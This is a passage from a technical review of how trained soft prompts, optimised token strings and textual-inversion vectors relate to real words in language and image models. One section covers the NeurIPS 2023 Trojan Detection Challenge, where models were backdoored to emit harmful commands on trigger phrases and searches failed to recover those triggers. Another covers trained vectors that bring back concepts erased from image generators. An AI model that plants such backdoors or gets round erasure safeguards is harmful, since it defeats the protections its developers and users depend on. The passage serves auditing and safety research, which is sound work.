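The starting word can remain nearest to a soft prompt vector even when most of the vector comes from training, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. If training adds a change at right angles to the starting embedding and three times as long, the vector's similarity to its starting word falls to 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32. That is about what Zhang and colleagues measured, and it is still far higher than the similarity to an unrelated word.

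In the sixth model, GPT-OSS, training hardly changed the vectors' direction, leaving them with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens. This was the mathematics prompt that closed most of the gap to the model trained by reinforcement learning, but before training the same prompt closed only 2%. Nearest-word projection would therefore return something close to the starting text, which had almost no effect. Ordinary training had produced the kind of mismatch between a prompt's nearest words and its effect that Khashabi and colleagues produced with anchors.

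*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a result that seems to favour nearest words. The researchers replaced each vector in their object-detection prompts with its nearest text token and retested the model. For six of eight kinds of picture, this did better than no prompt and kept about 33% of the gain from the trained vectors. For the other two it did worse than no prompt, so across all eight it kept about 24%. But the vectors had all started at the embedding of a space character, and their nearest tokens stayed close to it. It is hard to see how such tokens could describe the objects, and a fair comparison would also have to test plain spaces in place of the vectors.

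The same researchers compared the learned vectors with the model's vectors for small image patches. The nearest patches showed the object only when the question left out its name, so that the soft prompt had to supply it. For this model, a vector that stood in for a missing name had a more recognisable neighbour among image patches than among words. Replacing the vectors in the ordinary prompts with patches worked less well than replacing them with tokens, and with patches the model produced no usable detections for three kinds of picture. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (2025), Trabucco and colleagues study a similar mismatch in image models.

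Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts are separated from natural language, which is a broader reason to distrust nearest words. If a vector lies in a region apart from real words, even its nearest word may be far away.

This doesn't contradict the anchor experiments, which show that good prompts also exist close to words. Every vector has a nearest word, even if it is far from all of them, and a vector close to a word can still behave quite unlike it. The separation also doesn't have to hold for every soft prompt. The GPT-OSS vectors stayed almost exactly where the words are, at least in direction.

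### A weighted mixture of words

If no single word can translate a vector, several might. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, propose to write each vector as a weighted sum of word embeddings:

p ≈ r_1·e_1 + r_2·e_2 + … + r_V·e_V

The words with the largest weights r serve as the interpretation of the soft prompt p. The combination hypothesis is that some weighted sum of word embeddings always lies at least as close to p as the nearest single word does. This is trivially true, because giving the nearest word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0 produces a sum that is exactly as close.

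To choose the weights, Ju and colleagues minimise a loss designed to keep the sum close to the original vector and to give weight to words that, when placed in the prompt on their own, make the model's output resemble its output with the soft prompt. They require positive weights and penalise large totals, which favours short lists. Only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data can appear in the sum.

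They tested the method on BERT, using prompts of three vectors for four classification tasks. Each prompt had learned from 100 examples per class. The first three tasks in this table have two classes, so guessing would score 50%, and AGNews has four:

| Prompt | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original soft prompt | 78.4% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 86.5% |
| Nearest word for each vector | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
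| Weighted mixture | 75.2% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Top five words of the mixture, weights retrained | 74.8% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Five nearest words, weights retrained | 54.0% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| Five random words, weights retrained | 57.1% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.4% |

The mixtures kept much of the original performance, while the nearest words were no better than guessing on the two-class tasks. The top five words in each mixture also did better after retraining than random words or the nearest words, so the method picks out words useful for the task.

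However, useful words aren't necessarily what the original vector contained. The mixtures' squared distances from the trained vectors were only 4% to 11% smaller than those of the nearest words, yet the mixtures performed much better, so closeness alone can't explain their success. They are probably different inputs that also work, which the second part of the loss helped to find.

A weighted sum of word embeddings also lacks the order and grammar of a phrase. The top words for one of the SST-2 vectors were "quality", "drama", "dark", "taste" and "material". Ju and colleagues argue that adding embeddings is roughly equivalent to putting words side by side, but their derivation covers only a single linear layer. In a transformer, separate words occupy separate positions, and each gets its own share of attention.

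### Many mixtures for the same vector

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 coordinates. Writing a vector as an exact weighted sum of these embeddings means solving 768 equations with 30,522 unknown weights. Ju and colleagues note that such a system almost always has infinitely many solutions. There are at least 29,754 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum, and still at least 732 with only 1,500 candidate words.

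In the toy vocabulary, the trained vector (1.16, 0.86) equals both 0.58 × "salt" + 0.43 × "moon" and 1.08 × "salt" + 0.93 × "moon" + 1 × "briefly". The two sums are exact and have only positive weights, but they suggest different readings. A preference for small weights selects the first sum, which leaves out "briefly", the only word that has the same effect as the vector.

Requiring positive weights and penalising large ones can reduce the choice to one answer, but that answer then depends on the researcher's preferences. The other part of the loss is a better criterion because it measures each word's effect on the model. It still tests words one at a time, though, and a word can contribute to a mixture without having the right effect alone.

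Ju and colleagues showed how much these preferences matter by applying the method to prompts made of real words, where each word's correct translation is that word alone, with all the weight. In three prompts of three words each, six of the nine words received more than 20% of the weight, but "exactly" received 0.9%, "drama" 4.5% and "cat" 1.3%. For "exactly" and "drama", most of the missing weight seems to have gone to related words, since "completely" and "film" each got over 20%. For "cat", which doesn't help with film reviews, the result was a jumble. So the method could fail to recover a word even when the vector was exactly that word's embedding.

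The list of candidate words may make the results look more meaningful than they are. The candidates are frequent tokens from film reviews, and many are about films, so even a vector unrelated to films would get some film words in its interpretation. One control would be to interpret random vectors, or prompts trained on shuffled labels, and see whether the words look equally apt. Ju and colleagues report no such control, though they did limit their method to a single linear layer because, as Hewitt and Liang argued, a complex probe may learn the task by itself. They also ran every experiment with one random seed, so they didn't test whether separate runs give the same words.

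They did test one prediction from their word lists. "Taste" was among the top words for SST-2, which suggested that the prompt might make BERT respond to any favourable or unfavourable remark, even one not about the film. They added a sentence about tasty food to negative reviews and one about unpalatable food to positive reviews. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%. For a prompt trained on the full data set, it fell from 86.9% to 2.5%, so BERT almost always followed the remark about food.

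This weakness is real, and the researchers looked for it because of the interpretation. But finding it doesn't confirm that the vector contained "taste". A sentence about cats had nearly the same effect, although "cat" was not among the top words. Any clear judgement placed just before the prompt might have had a similar effect.

The best evidence for the mixtures comes from transfer to other models. A vector trained for BERT has no meaning in a model with a different embedding table, but the mixture's weights can be applied to the new model's embeddings of the same words. Ju and colleagues moved their prompts to three other models this way, without further training. In 8 of 12 cases, the mixtures beat every other method that needed no training on the new model, including nearest words and a handwritten template. On IMDB film reviews, the largest model scored 80.2% with the transferred mixtures,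 compared with 88.8% for a prompt trained on that model.

The same words and weights also worked in other models, which suggests that the chosen words push different models toward the same task. If the words had only been a convenient way to write down coordinates in BERT's embedding space, the same weights should have produced an arbitrary vector in another model. Because the method selected words for their effect on the task, this result is evidence about the words and doesn't show what the original vector represented. Ordinary phrases also sometimes worked better than the mixtures. On news topics, the plain template "News category:" scored 80.8% with one of the new models, while the transferred mixture scored 69.9%.

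## Searching over real words instead of free vectors

The words nearest to a soft prompt are misleading because a free vector can behave quite differently from the word closest to it. One remedy is to search only over real tokens. The resulting prompt doesn't have to be translated into words, and anyone can type it into another model. Several methods search this way and find prompts that work, but most of these prompts are unreadable. When researchers planted known phrases for such a search to recover, it found other inputs instead.

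### Using gradients to choose words

Gradient descent can't move gradually from one word to another, but the gradient can still suggest which words to try. Suppose one position in the prompt holds a token with embedding e, and g is the gradient of the loss at that position. For a replacement token with embedding e′, the estimated effect is:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

Given g, scoring the whole vocabulary takes only one dot product per token. But the estimate is accurate only for small steps, and replacing one word with another isn't a small step. The search therefore runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. AutoPrompt improves one position at a time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used successor, considers replacements at every position in each round.

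The toy vocabulary of "salt", "moon" and "briefly" shows why the search has to check the actual loss. In that example, a short answer became more likely as the product of the vector's two coordinates rose. If the search starts at "salt", or (2, 0), the product is 0. The gradient estimate from there is 4 for "moon" and −2 for "briefly", but the actual products are 0 and 1. Relying on the estimate would therefore lead the search to choose "moon", which has no effect, when testing both words would have led it to "briefly".

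### "Explorers voting municipal → consecrated"

For facts about the positions people held, AutoPrompt produced the template "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___". Zhong and colleagues found that BERT completed it with "bishop" for every subject in the test. AutoPrompt had discarded prompts that contained proper nouns or the answers to try to prevent such shortcuts.

"Consecrated" is a clue, since "consecrated bishop" is a natural phrase, but someone who read only the prompt could hardly guess that it makes BERT ignore the person's name. AutoPrompt's template for citizenship ends in "badminton pieces internationally representing", where only the last word or two would naturally come before a country's name. Zhong and colleagues note that even with real tokens, it is rarely clear why a prompt produces a particular answer.

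### A contest with known answers

The odd string could still be the closest thing BERT has to a prompt for positions held, since nobody knows what the right prompt would be. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, provided cases with a known answer. The organisers trained language models from the Pythia family to respond to 1,000 trigger phrases, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs, such as commands that tamper with a computer. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap."

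Entrants received the altered model, the original model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. The scoring used BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many word sequences two texts share. The success score compared the model's output with the planted output. The recall score compared the submitted phrases with the true triggers:

recall = average, over true triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted phrases x

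Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that a winning entry had a success score of 98.7% for producing the intended outputs but a recall of 16.7% for finding the triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have had a recall of 14% to 17%, because short texts share some word sequences by chance. One baseline method had a success score of only 3.0% and a recall of 13.1%, so the winning entry was much better at producing the outputs but only slightly better at finding the triggers.

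Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, help explain why. Their team, which won the track for the smaller model, started GCG from true triggers, and it stayed there for only about 33% of them. For the rest, it found nearby strings that made the planted output more likely, and 50 rounds of search cut the loss by about 30%. A search guided by the output therefore tends to move away from the true trigger even when it starts there. The team tried and failed to make the objective favour true triggers.

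When entrants started from a known trigger for one output, they often found an input for an unrelated output much faster, sometimes within three rounds. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that training had linked the behaviours the organisers planted in the model, but the faster searches didn't reveal the wording of the triggers.

The contest was hard in some ways. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and BLEU gives little credit for a paraphrase. Also, a sentence about investing has no natural connection to a computer command, whereas a real concept affects many behaviours, which might make its name easier to find. The contest was easier in other ways, because entrants had the exact outputs, a fifth of the triggers and the original model, which an auditor would rarely have. Entrants found inputs that worked, but these didn't identify the phrases the model had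 learned, even though it had certainly stored the associations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this gap casts doubt on using such searches to audit models. It also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but nobody has yet tested this on larger models.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with readable prompts and looked for unreadable ones with the same effect. They collected 100 outputs for each readable prompt p* and used GCG to find a token string p that made those outputs as likely as possible. They measured how closely the two prompts matched with an estimate of KL divergence:

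distance = average, over outputs d, of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the search on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, found an unreadable string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "cation of stars efect". At a distance of 4.4, this string was a much closer match for the original than the sensible paraphrase GPT-4 suggested when asked to guess the prompt from the same outputs. That paraphrase, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3.

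However, the search started from GPT-4's guess, so recognisable words in the string, such as "of stars", may have survived from that guess. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, its results were only about as close to the original prompts as GPT-4's guesses were.

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of these strings to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 strings, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, got it for 71.

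Successful transfer shows that the strings do not depend only on accidents of one model's embedding table, which a soft prompt cannot show directly. But one of the strings contains "aerate soil", which would probably make any competent model write about aerating soil. The judge also checked only whether a response answered the prompt, a much looser standard than matching output probabilities. Finding out what the strange tokens contribute in other models would require testing the readable words alone. In the original models, the strange tokens did seem to matter, because replacing one token with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the output more in the unreadable strings than in the readable prompts.

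How well a prompt transfers between models of different sizes depends on the method or the task. Melamed and colleagues found that strings from larger Pythia models worked well on smaller ones, while strings from smaller models did worse on larger ones. *RLPrompt* (2022), which trains a network to write prompts, reports the opposite for classifying a text's sentiment. Its prompts from small models worked as well or better on large ones, and those from large models did much worse on small ones.

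### The case for shared meaning

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the best case that unreadable strings carry meaning for many models. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted symbols, and then replaced tokens to make two models as likely as possible to translate the string back into the original. They gave the finished strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, followed by ordinary questions about the content. Some texts described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were simple school mathematics problems. These are the average scores of the five models:

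| Text given to the model | Invented entities | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable string after the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words and symbols before the search | 54% | 27% |

The search added 26 or 27 points on models that weren't used in it, so its changes must have helped in a way that different models share. Duan and colleagues also trained models on unreadable versions of instructions, paired with normal answers. On a broad set of tests, Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 63.1% after training with no instructions. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores in the same order were 60.5%, 60.5% and 58.2%, so training on the answers alone worked nearly as well.

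The shared meaning seems to come mostly from ordinary words. Duan and colleagues found that the most influential tokens were usually words from the original text, and that the models partly restored their order internally. One of the mathematics strings, for example, still contains "collected", "starfish" and "arms". When the researchers did not let the search use the original words, the results were much worse. Models can evidently recover a sentence from jumbled words better than people can, but this is different from having their own names for things.

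Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a similar view by testing the individual tokens in unreadable prompts. They used GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the output. The last token was the hardest to replace, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation, as "consecrated" does with "bishop". Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

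Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output to match. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". But such clear cases were rare, and the general tendency was weak. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the new prompt word was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original prompt word.

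Readable prompts share some of these properties. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in readable prompts and still get the same continuation, often leaving only a telegraphic list of words. Unreadable prompts may therefore rely on the loose way a model handles any text rather than on a special code.

Two prompts with the same effect can still put the model in different internal states. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers that used a few of a model's internal activations to distinguish unreadable prompts from their readable counterparts with high accuracy. Switching off those activations affected both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so the difference doesn't show that they use separate mechanisms. But matching outputs are not enough to show that an unreadable prompt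 and a readable one have the same representation.

### What readability costs

One of Patel and colleagues' two criteria for an interpretable prompt is *faithfulness*, which means that the prompt's translation into words captures what the trained prompt does. They propose measuring it by the distance between the prompt's vectors and the nearest embeddings, or by how much the model's outputs or performance differ between the prompt and its translation. Distance is a poor measure, because Khashabi and colleagues' anchored prompts were very close to words that described the wrong task. The other two measures would reveal the mismatch.

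*Scrutability* means that a person can understand the words. Patel and colleagues approximate this with perplexity, calculated by the language model GPT2-XL:

perplexity = exp(average, over tokens, of −log P(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 100 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Natural text usually has a lower perplexity than a random string.

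A prompt made of real tokens is automatically faithful, so Patel and colleagues only needed to make it readable. They first tried PEZ, which updates a set of free vectors using gradients calculated at the nearest real tokens. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while soft prompts scored 62%. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the soft prompts may only have switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

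They then modified RLPrompt, which rewards a prompt-writing network for accuracy, by adding a reward for low perplexity. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Prompt length | Accuracy, original reward | Accuracy, with perplexity reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 71% |
| 15 tokens | 78% | 69% |

The prompts lost accuracy and became only slightly more readable. The five-token prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The longer prompt became a list that repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State", since repetition is predictable and so has low perplexity. Patel and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a flawed measure of readability, or that soft prompts may have no meaningful interpretation as prompts. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it used DistilGPT2, a very small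 model. With a fluency constraint, the original RLPrompt work did find one readable prompt, "I love my life (", for rewriting text in a positive tone.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the search produces gibberish because it asks the wrong question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20-token prompts outnumber 15-token outputs by about 3 × 10^23 to 1, so a great many prompts must lead to the same output, and almost none of them are readable. Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore weigh how well a prompt q produces the answer a against how likely q is as text:

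P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and has a probability of 10^−12 as text, while a meaningless string gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and has a probability of 10^−40 as text. The string makes the answer three times as likely, but the question is about 3 × 10^27 times as probable as the string when the two probabilities for each are multiplied.

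They tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. They started from questions written by a second model, trained to generate questions from answers, then made random edits and accepted or rejected them according to the formula. The resulting prompts were more fluent than those from any other method tested, and the Llama model assigned the answers only slightly lower probability than it did with the true questions. Adding P(q) to GCG and starting from random tokens still produced unreadable prompts, so the starting point and the search method also matter.

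This is a much better trade-off than Patel and colleagues achieved, but the readability comes partly from the models' earlier training. Both models had been trained on questions from the same collection, so they had learned what such questions look like. A fluent result shows that a plausible question can lead to the answer, but it isn't a translation of the meaningless string that also leads there. Many other fluent questions may have the same answer.

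## Image models: many unrelated vectors for one object

Researchers rarely know exactly what a language model was trained on, but they can test an image generator on an object that was almost certainly not in its training data, such as a toy from their own shelf. A trained vector can make the generator draw that toy too. For more familiar objects, Trabucco and colleagues found vectors that produced the object but were close to unrelated words.

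### A new word for one teapot

A text-to-image generator has two main parts. A text encoder turns the embeddings of the user's words into a code, and a second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the code, until a picture remains. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, left both parts unchanged and trained a single embedding for an invented word, S*, from three to five photographs of one object. They called the method textual inversion:

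1. Start the vector v for S* at the embedding of a rough description, such as "sculpture" or "cat".
2. Compress one of the photographs into a smaller array of numbers and add random noise ε to it. Call the result z_t, where t is the noise level.
3. Give the network z_t, t and the code c(v) for a neutral phrase such as "A photo of S*", and let it predict the noise.
4. Shift v slightly to make the prediction better, and repeat.

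In plain notation, the trained vector is:

v* = the v that minimises the average of |ε − prediction(z_t, t, c(v))|²

The network can separate noise from the picture more accurately if the text describes the picture. Training therefore moves v toward whatever description of the object most improves this separation.

Gal and colleagues asked people to write captions that would let an artist recreate the object, and compared these captions with the trained vectors. Captions of up to 30 words conveyed the most prominent features but lost details such as the colour pattern of a teapot, which the vector reproduced. The vector also worked in new sentences, so the generator could draw S* on a beach, as an oil painting or, when S* was a bowl, with food in it.

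If the teapot is one of a kind, the generator can't have stored its appearance, so the photographs must have supplied it through the vector. This argument doesn't work for the Furby in the study, a mass-produced toy that could easily have been in the training data.

### What the vector adds and what the generator knew

The network has to provide most of the detail in a new picture, including how glazed pottery reflects light and what a teapot looks like from behind, because the vector is too small to hold it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open generator, an input vector has 768 numbers, about a twentieth of the 16,384 in the compressed form of a single picture.

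The vector has enough room to specify which teapot to draw. Suppose the generator could vary 100 visual traits, such as the curve of the spout or the shade of the glaze, and each trait had 1,000 settings. Specifying all 100 settings would take about 1,000 bits. The generator may have learned each trait from other objects, even if this combination never appeared in its training data. In that case, it has stored the traits but not the particular teapot.

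*SuMa* (2025) reports a pattern in textual inversion that fits this division. Early in training, the learned vectors contain little or no information about the target. Midway through, they produce its general meaning with some similar features, and they produce a close likeness only later.

Some of the word-like behaviour of S*, as in the example of the bowl that can hold food, may come from the word Gal and colleagues started with. They chose a word for the general kind of object, and the vector may have kept what the generator associates with it. S* also takes the place of a noun, and how the encoder processes it depends a good deal on the surrounding sentence. Researchers would have to start from words that don't fit the object to find out how much the starting word matters.

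### Forty concepts and ten anchors each

Trabucco and colleagues did this on a large scale with three models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates pictures, OWL-v2 finds the objects in a picture that match a text, and a version of CLIP classifies pictures by choosing the text that fits best. All three have a text encoder, so they can take trained vectors as input.

The researchers chose ten concepts from each of four image collections: ImageNet, DreamBooth, COCO and PASCAL VOC. Most were everyday categories such as gorillas, scissors and trains, while the DreamBooth concepts were individual objects, such as one particular vase. Each concept had eight training images. For every concept, they trained prompts near ten different anchor words and limited how far a vector could move from its anchor:

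|v − e_anchor| / (distance from e_anchor to the nearest other word) ≤ δ

Here e_anchor is the anchor's embedding. Whenever a training step took the vector past the limit, the method moved it back to the boundary. Three models, 40 concepts, ten anchors and four values of δ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1) gave 4,800 trained prompts, each with four vectors.

A vector with δ below 0.5 is always closer to the anchor than to any other word. In the toy vocabulary, the trained vector (1.16, 0.86) is 1.20 from "salt", and "salt" is 2.83 from its nearest neighbour, "moon", so the vector's δ is 0.43.

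Performance levelled off at δ = 0.5 for all three models and all four collections, so prompts could achieve the best results while staying close to the anchor. A prompt closest to "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Prompts near "vase" and near "candle" made it draw almost identical pictures of a toy duck.

Trabucco and colleagues then compared anchors that named the target with anchors that named something else, at δ = 0.5, and found no noticeable difference in performance. Khashabi and colleagues had found a similar result for language models.

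This result is more informative than it would be for unknown objects, because the models were surely familiar with these everyday categories. Stable Diffusion had already learned what a gorilla looks like and could produce one from the word "gorilla". Training near an unrelated word still found another input that produced gorillas. A trained vector can therefore be far from an object's name even when the model has learned both the object and the name.

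The experiment shows that unrelated anchors work equally well for producing the right kind of object, but not that they reproduce a particular object equally well. A second CLIP model scored each generated picture by choosing which of the collection's ten concepts it showed, so a picture of the wrong vase would still count as correct if none of the other nine concepts looked more like it.

*SuMa* gives a different kind of evidence that one target has many vectors. It applied textual inversion to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in successive rounds. The vectors from each of the first four rounds contained substantial information about the target. For some targets, including golf balls and Van Gogh's style, that information was probably gone by the fifth round.

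### Moving a vector to another model

If a trained vector were a model's word for an object, it should be possible to translate it into another model's word for the same object. Real words offer a way to build the translator. More than 40,000 words occur in the vocabularies of both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OWL-v2. If x(w) and y(w) are a word's embeddings in two models, Trabucco and colleagues look for the matrix T that best converts one into the other:

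T = the matrix that minimises the average, over shared words w, of |x(w) − T·y(w)|²

The researchers tested T on the anchor words, which they had left out when fitting it. The converted embeddings worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own in almost every case, with a slightly larger drop in performance for detection.

Trained prompts usually did much worse. This table shows the best result for each direction on any of the four collections, for prompts trained without a distance limit. The percentages are relative to prompts trained directly on the receiving model:

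| Trained for | Moved to | Best relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Generation | 84% (PASCAL VOC) |
| Classification | Detection | 28% (ImageNet) |
| Generation | Classification | 59% (COCO) |
| Generation | Detection | 28% (ImageNet) |
| Detection | Generation | 30% (PASCAL VOC) |
| Detection | Classification | 26% (COCO) |

The 84% is an exception. Prompts moved from the classifier to the generator produced the common categories in PASCAL VOC but missed the fine details of individual DreamBooth objects. A classifier only has to tell the target from other things, so its prompts may never have contained those details.

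Replacing T with a small neural network gave marginally worse results, which suggests that the failures did not happen because T was too simple. Trabucco and colleagues also tested whether T works only exactly at the embeddings of words. They added random noise to the anchor embeddings before converting them, and the noisy vectors still transferred well. They conclude that the trained vectors fail because of what training did to them, and not just because they lie between words.

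The noise test is weaker than it looks. A noisy vector for "cat" only has to make the second model draw a cat, which can happen even if the conversion, T, distorts the noise. But when a vector near "cat" produces a vase, it does so because of its small difference from "cat", so T has to preserve that difference. T may be least accurate for such differences, since the researchers fitted it to words and not to the directions that training uses. The failures still count against the idea that the vectors are names, because T was accurate enough for real names.

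A linear conversion turns a weighted sum of words into the same weighted sum of converted words, which is essentially how Ju and colleagues successfully moved their word mixtures between language models. The vectors that failed to transfer here are also weighted sums of words, so having that form is evidently not enough for a vector to transfer. Ju and colleagues' choice of words probably mattered as well.

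### Strawberries that become sombreros

Trabucco and colleagues also examined how the text encoder processes a trained vector. They took prompts anchored at "strawberry" and trained to produce a sombrero, stopped the 24-layer encoder at different depths, and generated images from its intermediate output. The generator drew strawberries when only the early layers were used, and drew the sombrero only when the later layers were included. The encoder's internal activity clustered by anchor word in the early layers and had separated by target by the last layer.

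This follows partly from the set-up. The first layers will process a vector that must stay close to "strawberry" much like "strawberry" itself, so any difference has to grow through the later layers. Khashabi and colleagues had suggested this mechanism for language models. Running the same test on vectors trained without a distance limit would show whether late changes are typical of trained vectors.

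The finding affects where to look for a named concept. The drawing network receives only the encoder's final code, so it may well treat a sombrero from a trained vector the same way as one from the word "sombrero". If so, the vector reaches the model's usual representation late and by an unusual route, and its position at the input doesn't show which representation it will reach. When Trabucco and colleagues moved prompts from the classifier to the generator, activity in the later layers no longer separated by target.

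### How far the comparison with attacks goes

Trabucco and colleagues conclude that their trained prompts resemble adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack on an image classifier uses gradients to change a picture's pixels very slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Training a prompt likewise starts from an arbitrary input, changes it by a limited amount and overrides what the model would normally do.

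The comparison with adversarial pictures fits less well in two respects. A picture of a panda altered to fool a classifier still shows a panda, so the classifier is wrong about it, but nobody has defined a correct meaning for a vector between "cat" and its neighbours, so the generator can't get it wrong. Adversarial pictures made for one classifier also often fool others, so failure to transfer isn't a reliable sign of an attack.

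The vectors also depend on stored content, which the comparison may obscure. To draw new pictures of a gorilla after seeing eight, a generator must have stored a lot of information about animals, fur and light. The comparison does illustrate that the input gives no reliable clue to the output.

### Concepts that developers tried to erase

Developers sometimes edit an image generator to stop it from drawing certain concepts, such as nudity or an artist's style. Typing the concept's name then produces something else. To test whether the edit removed the concept or only disconnected its name, researchers often train a vector on pictures of the concept and see whether the edited model draws it again.

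In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) applied this kind of test to video generators. They give the usual argument that, because the weights stay frozen, any successful recovery "must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". The same argument would imply that Gal and colleagues' generator had already stored a stranger's teapot. Xie and colleagues trained their vectors on videos of the target, so the vectors could have supplied part of the recovered content. They are more cautious about failed recoveries, which they say don't prove that the concept is gone.

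The most systematic comparison is by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish *guidance-based avoidance*, in which the edited model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from *destruction-based removal*, in which the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ten kinds of object and three art styles. A classifier then measured how often the concept appeared:

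| Erasure method | Concept's name | Trained vector | Name with extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

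The last column shows how well the edited model still drew other things. Trained vectors brought the concept back most often after UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which change only the layers through which the text influences the picture. One would expect this if the edits had stopped the name from producing the concept but left the rest of the model unchanged.

The same kind of search succeeded 71% of the time on a model edited with one method and almost never on a model edited with another, which also shows that the vector can't produce a concept by itself. But the models on which the search failed most often had also become worse at drawing unrelated things. They may have lost the concept, or they may have become harder to steer with any trained vector.

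Training vectors for a new object on each edited model would help distinguish between these explanations. If the gradient-ascent model could learn an unfamiliar teapot but not a church, the edit must have damaged something the model needs to draw churches in particular. If the UCE model learned equally complicated unfamiliar buildings as easily as it recovered churches, recovering churches would be poor evidence that it had kept the concept. Even then, a church consists largely of walls, windows and towers, which the model must keep to draw other buildings. Lu and colleagues compared edited models with one another and with the original, but not with a model that had never seen the concept.

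Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built something close to such a control model in *Opt-In Art*. They trained a generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings and drawings, though a few pictures of art slipped through. They then taught it the styles of 17 artists from 9 to 50 paintings each. In a user study, its imitations were about as good as those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same extra training. So an edited model could quickly learn Van Gogh's style from a few examples without having already stored it.

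Ren and colleagues trained a LoRA as well as a new word, so their method could supply more of the style than a vector alone could. How much a method supplies seems to matter. StyleAligned, which takes a style from a reference without training, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the generator without paintings. Success with StyleAligned would be better evidence of what the model had learned.

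The input that recovers an erased concept can also be the random noise from which generation starts. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested models edited with nine erasure methods. They found that, with suitable starting noise, the models reproduced given pictures of the erased concepts in good quality, and they conclude that the concepts persist. But the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it could hold the whole picture.

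Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to guard against unnatural inputs by checking that this noise was about as probable as the noise for ordinary photographs, and it mostly was. But the probability of such a noise vector depends only on its length, so the check can't measure how much of the picture the vector's direction encodes. As with text, material newer than the model would be a good control.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used stricter controls and changed the model's internal activity instead of its input. They took a pattern associated with the concept from the original model and added it to the edited one. Across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, the concept appeared in an average of 40% of pictures, compared with 2% for random patterns of the same strength and 4% for patterns from another concept. These figures come from an exploratory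 analysis. In a fresh test on one combination, the concept appeared in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none with random patterns.

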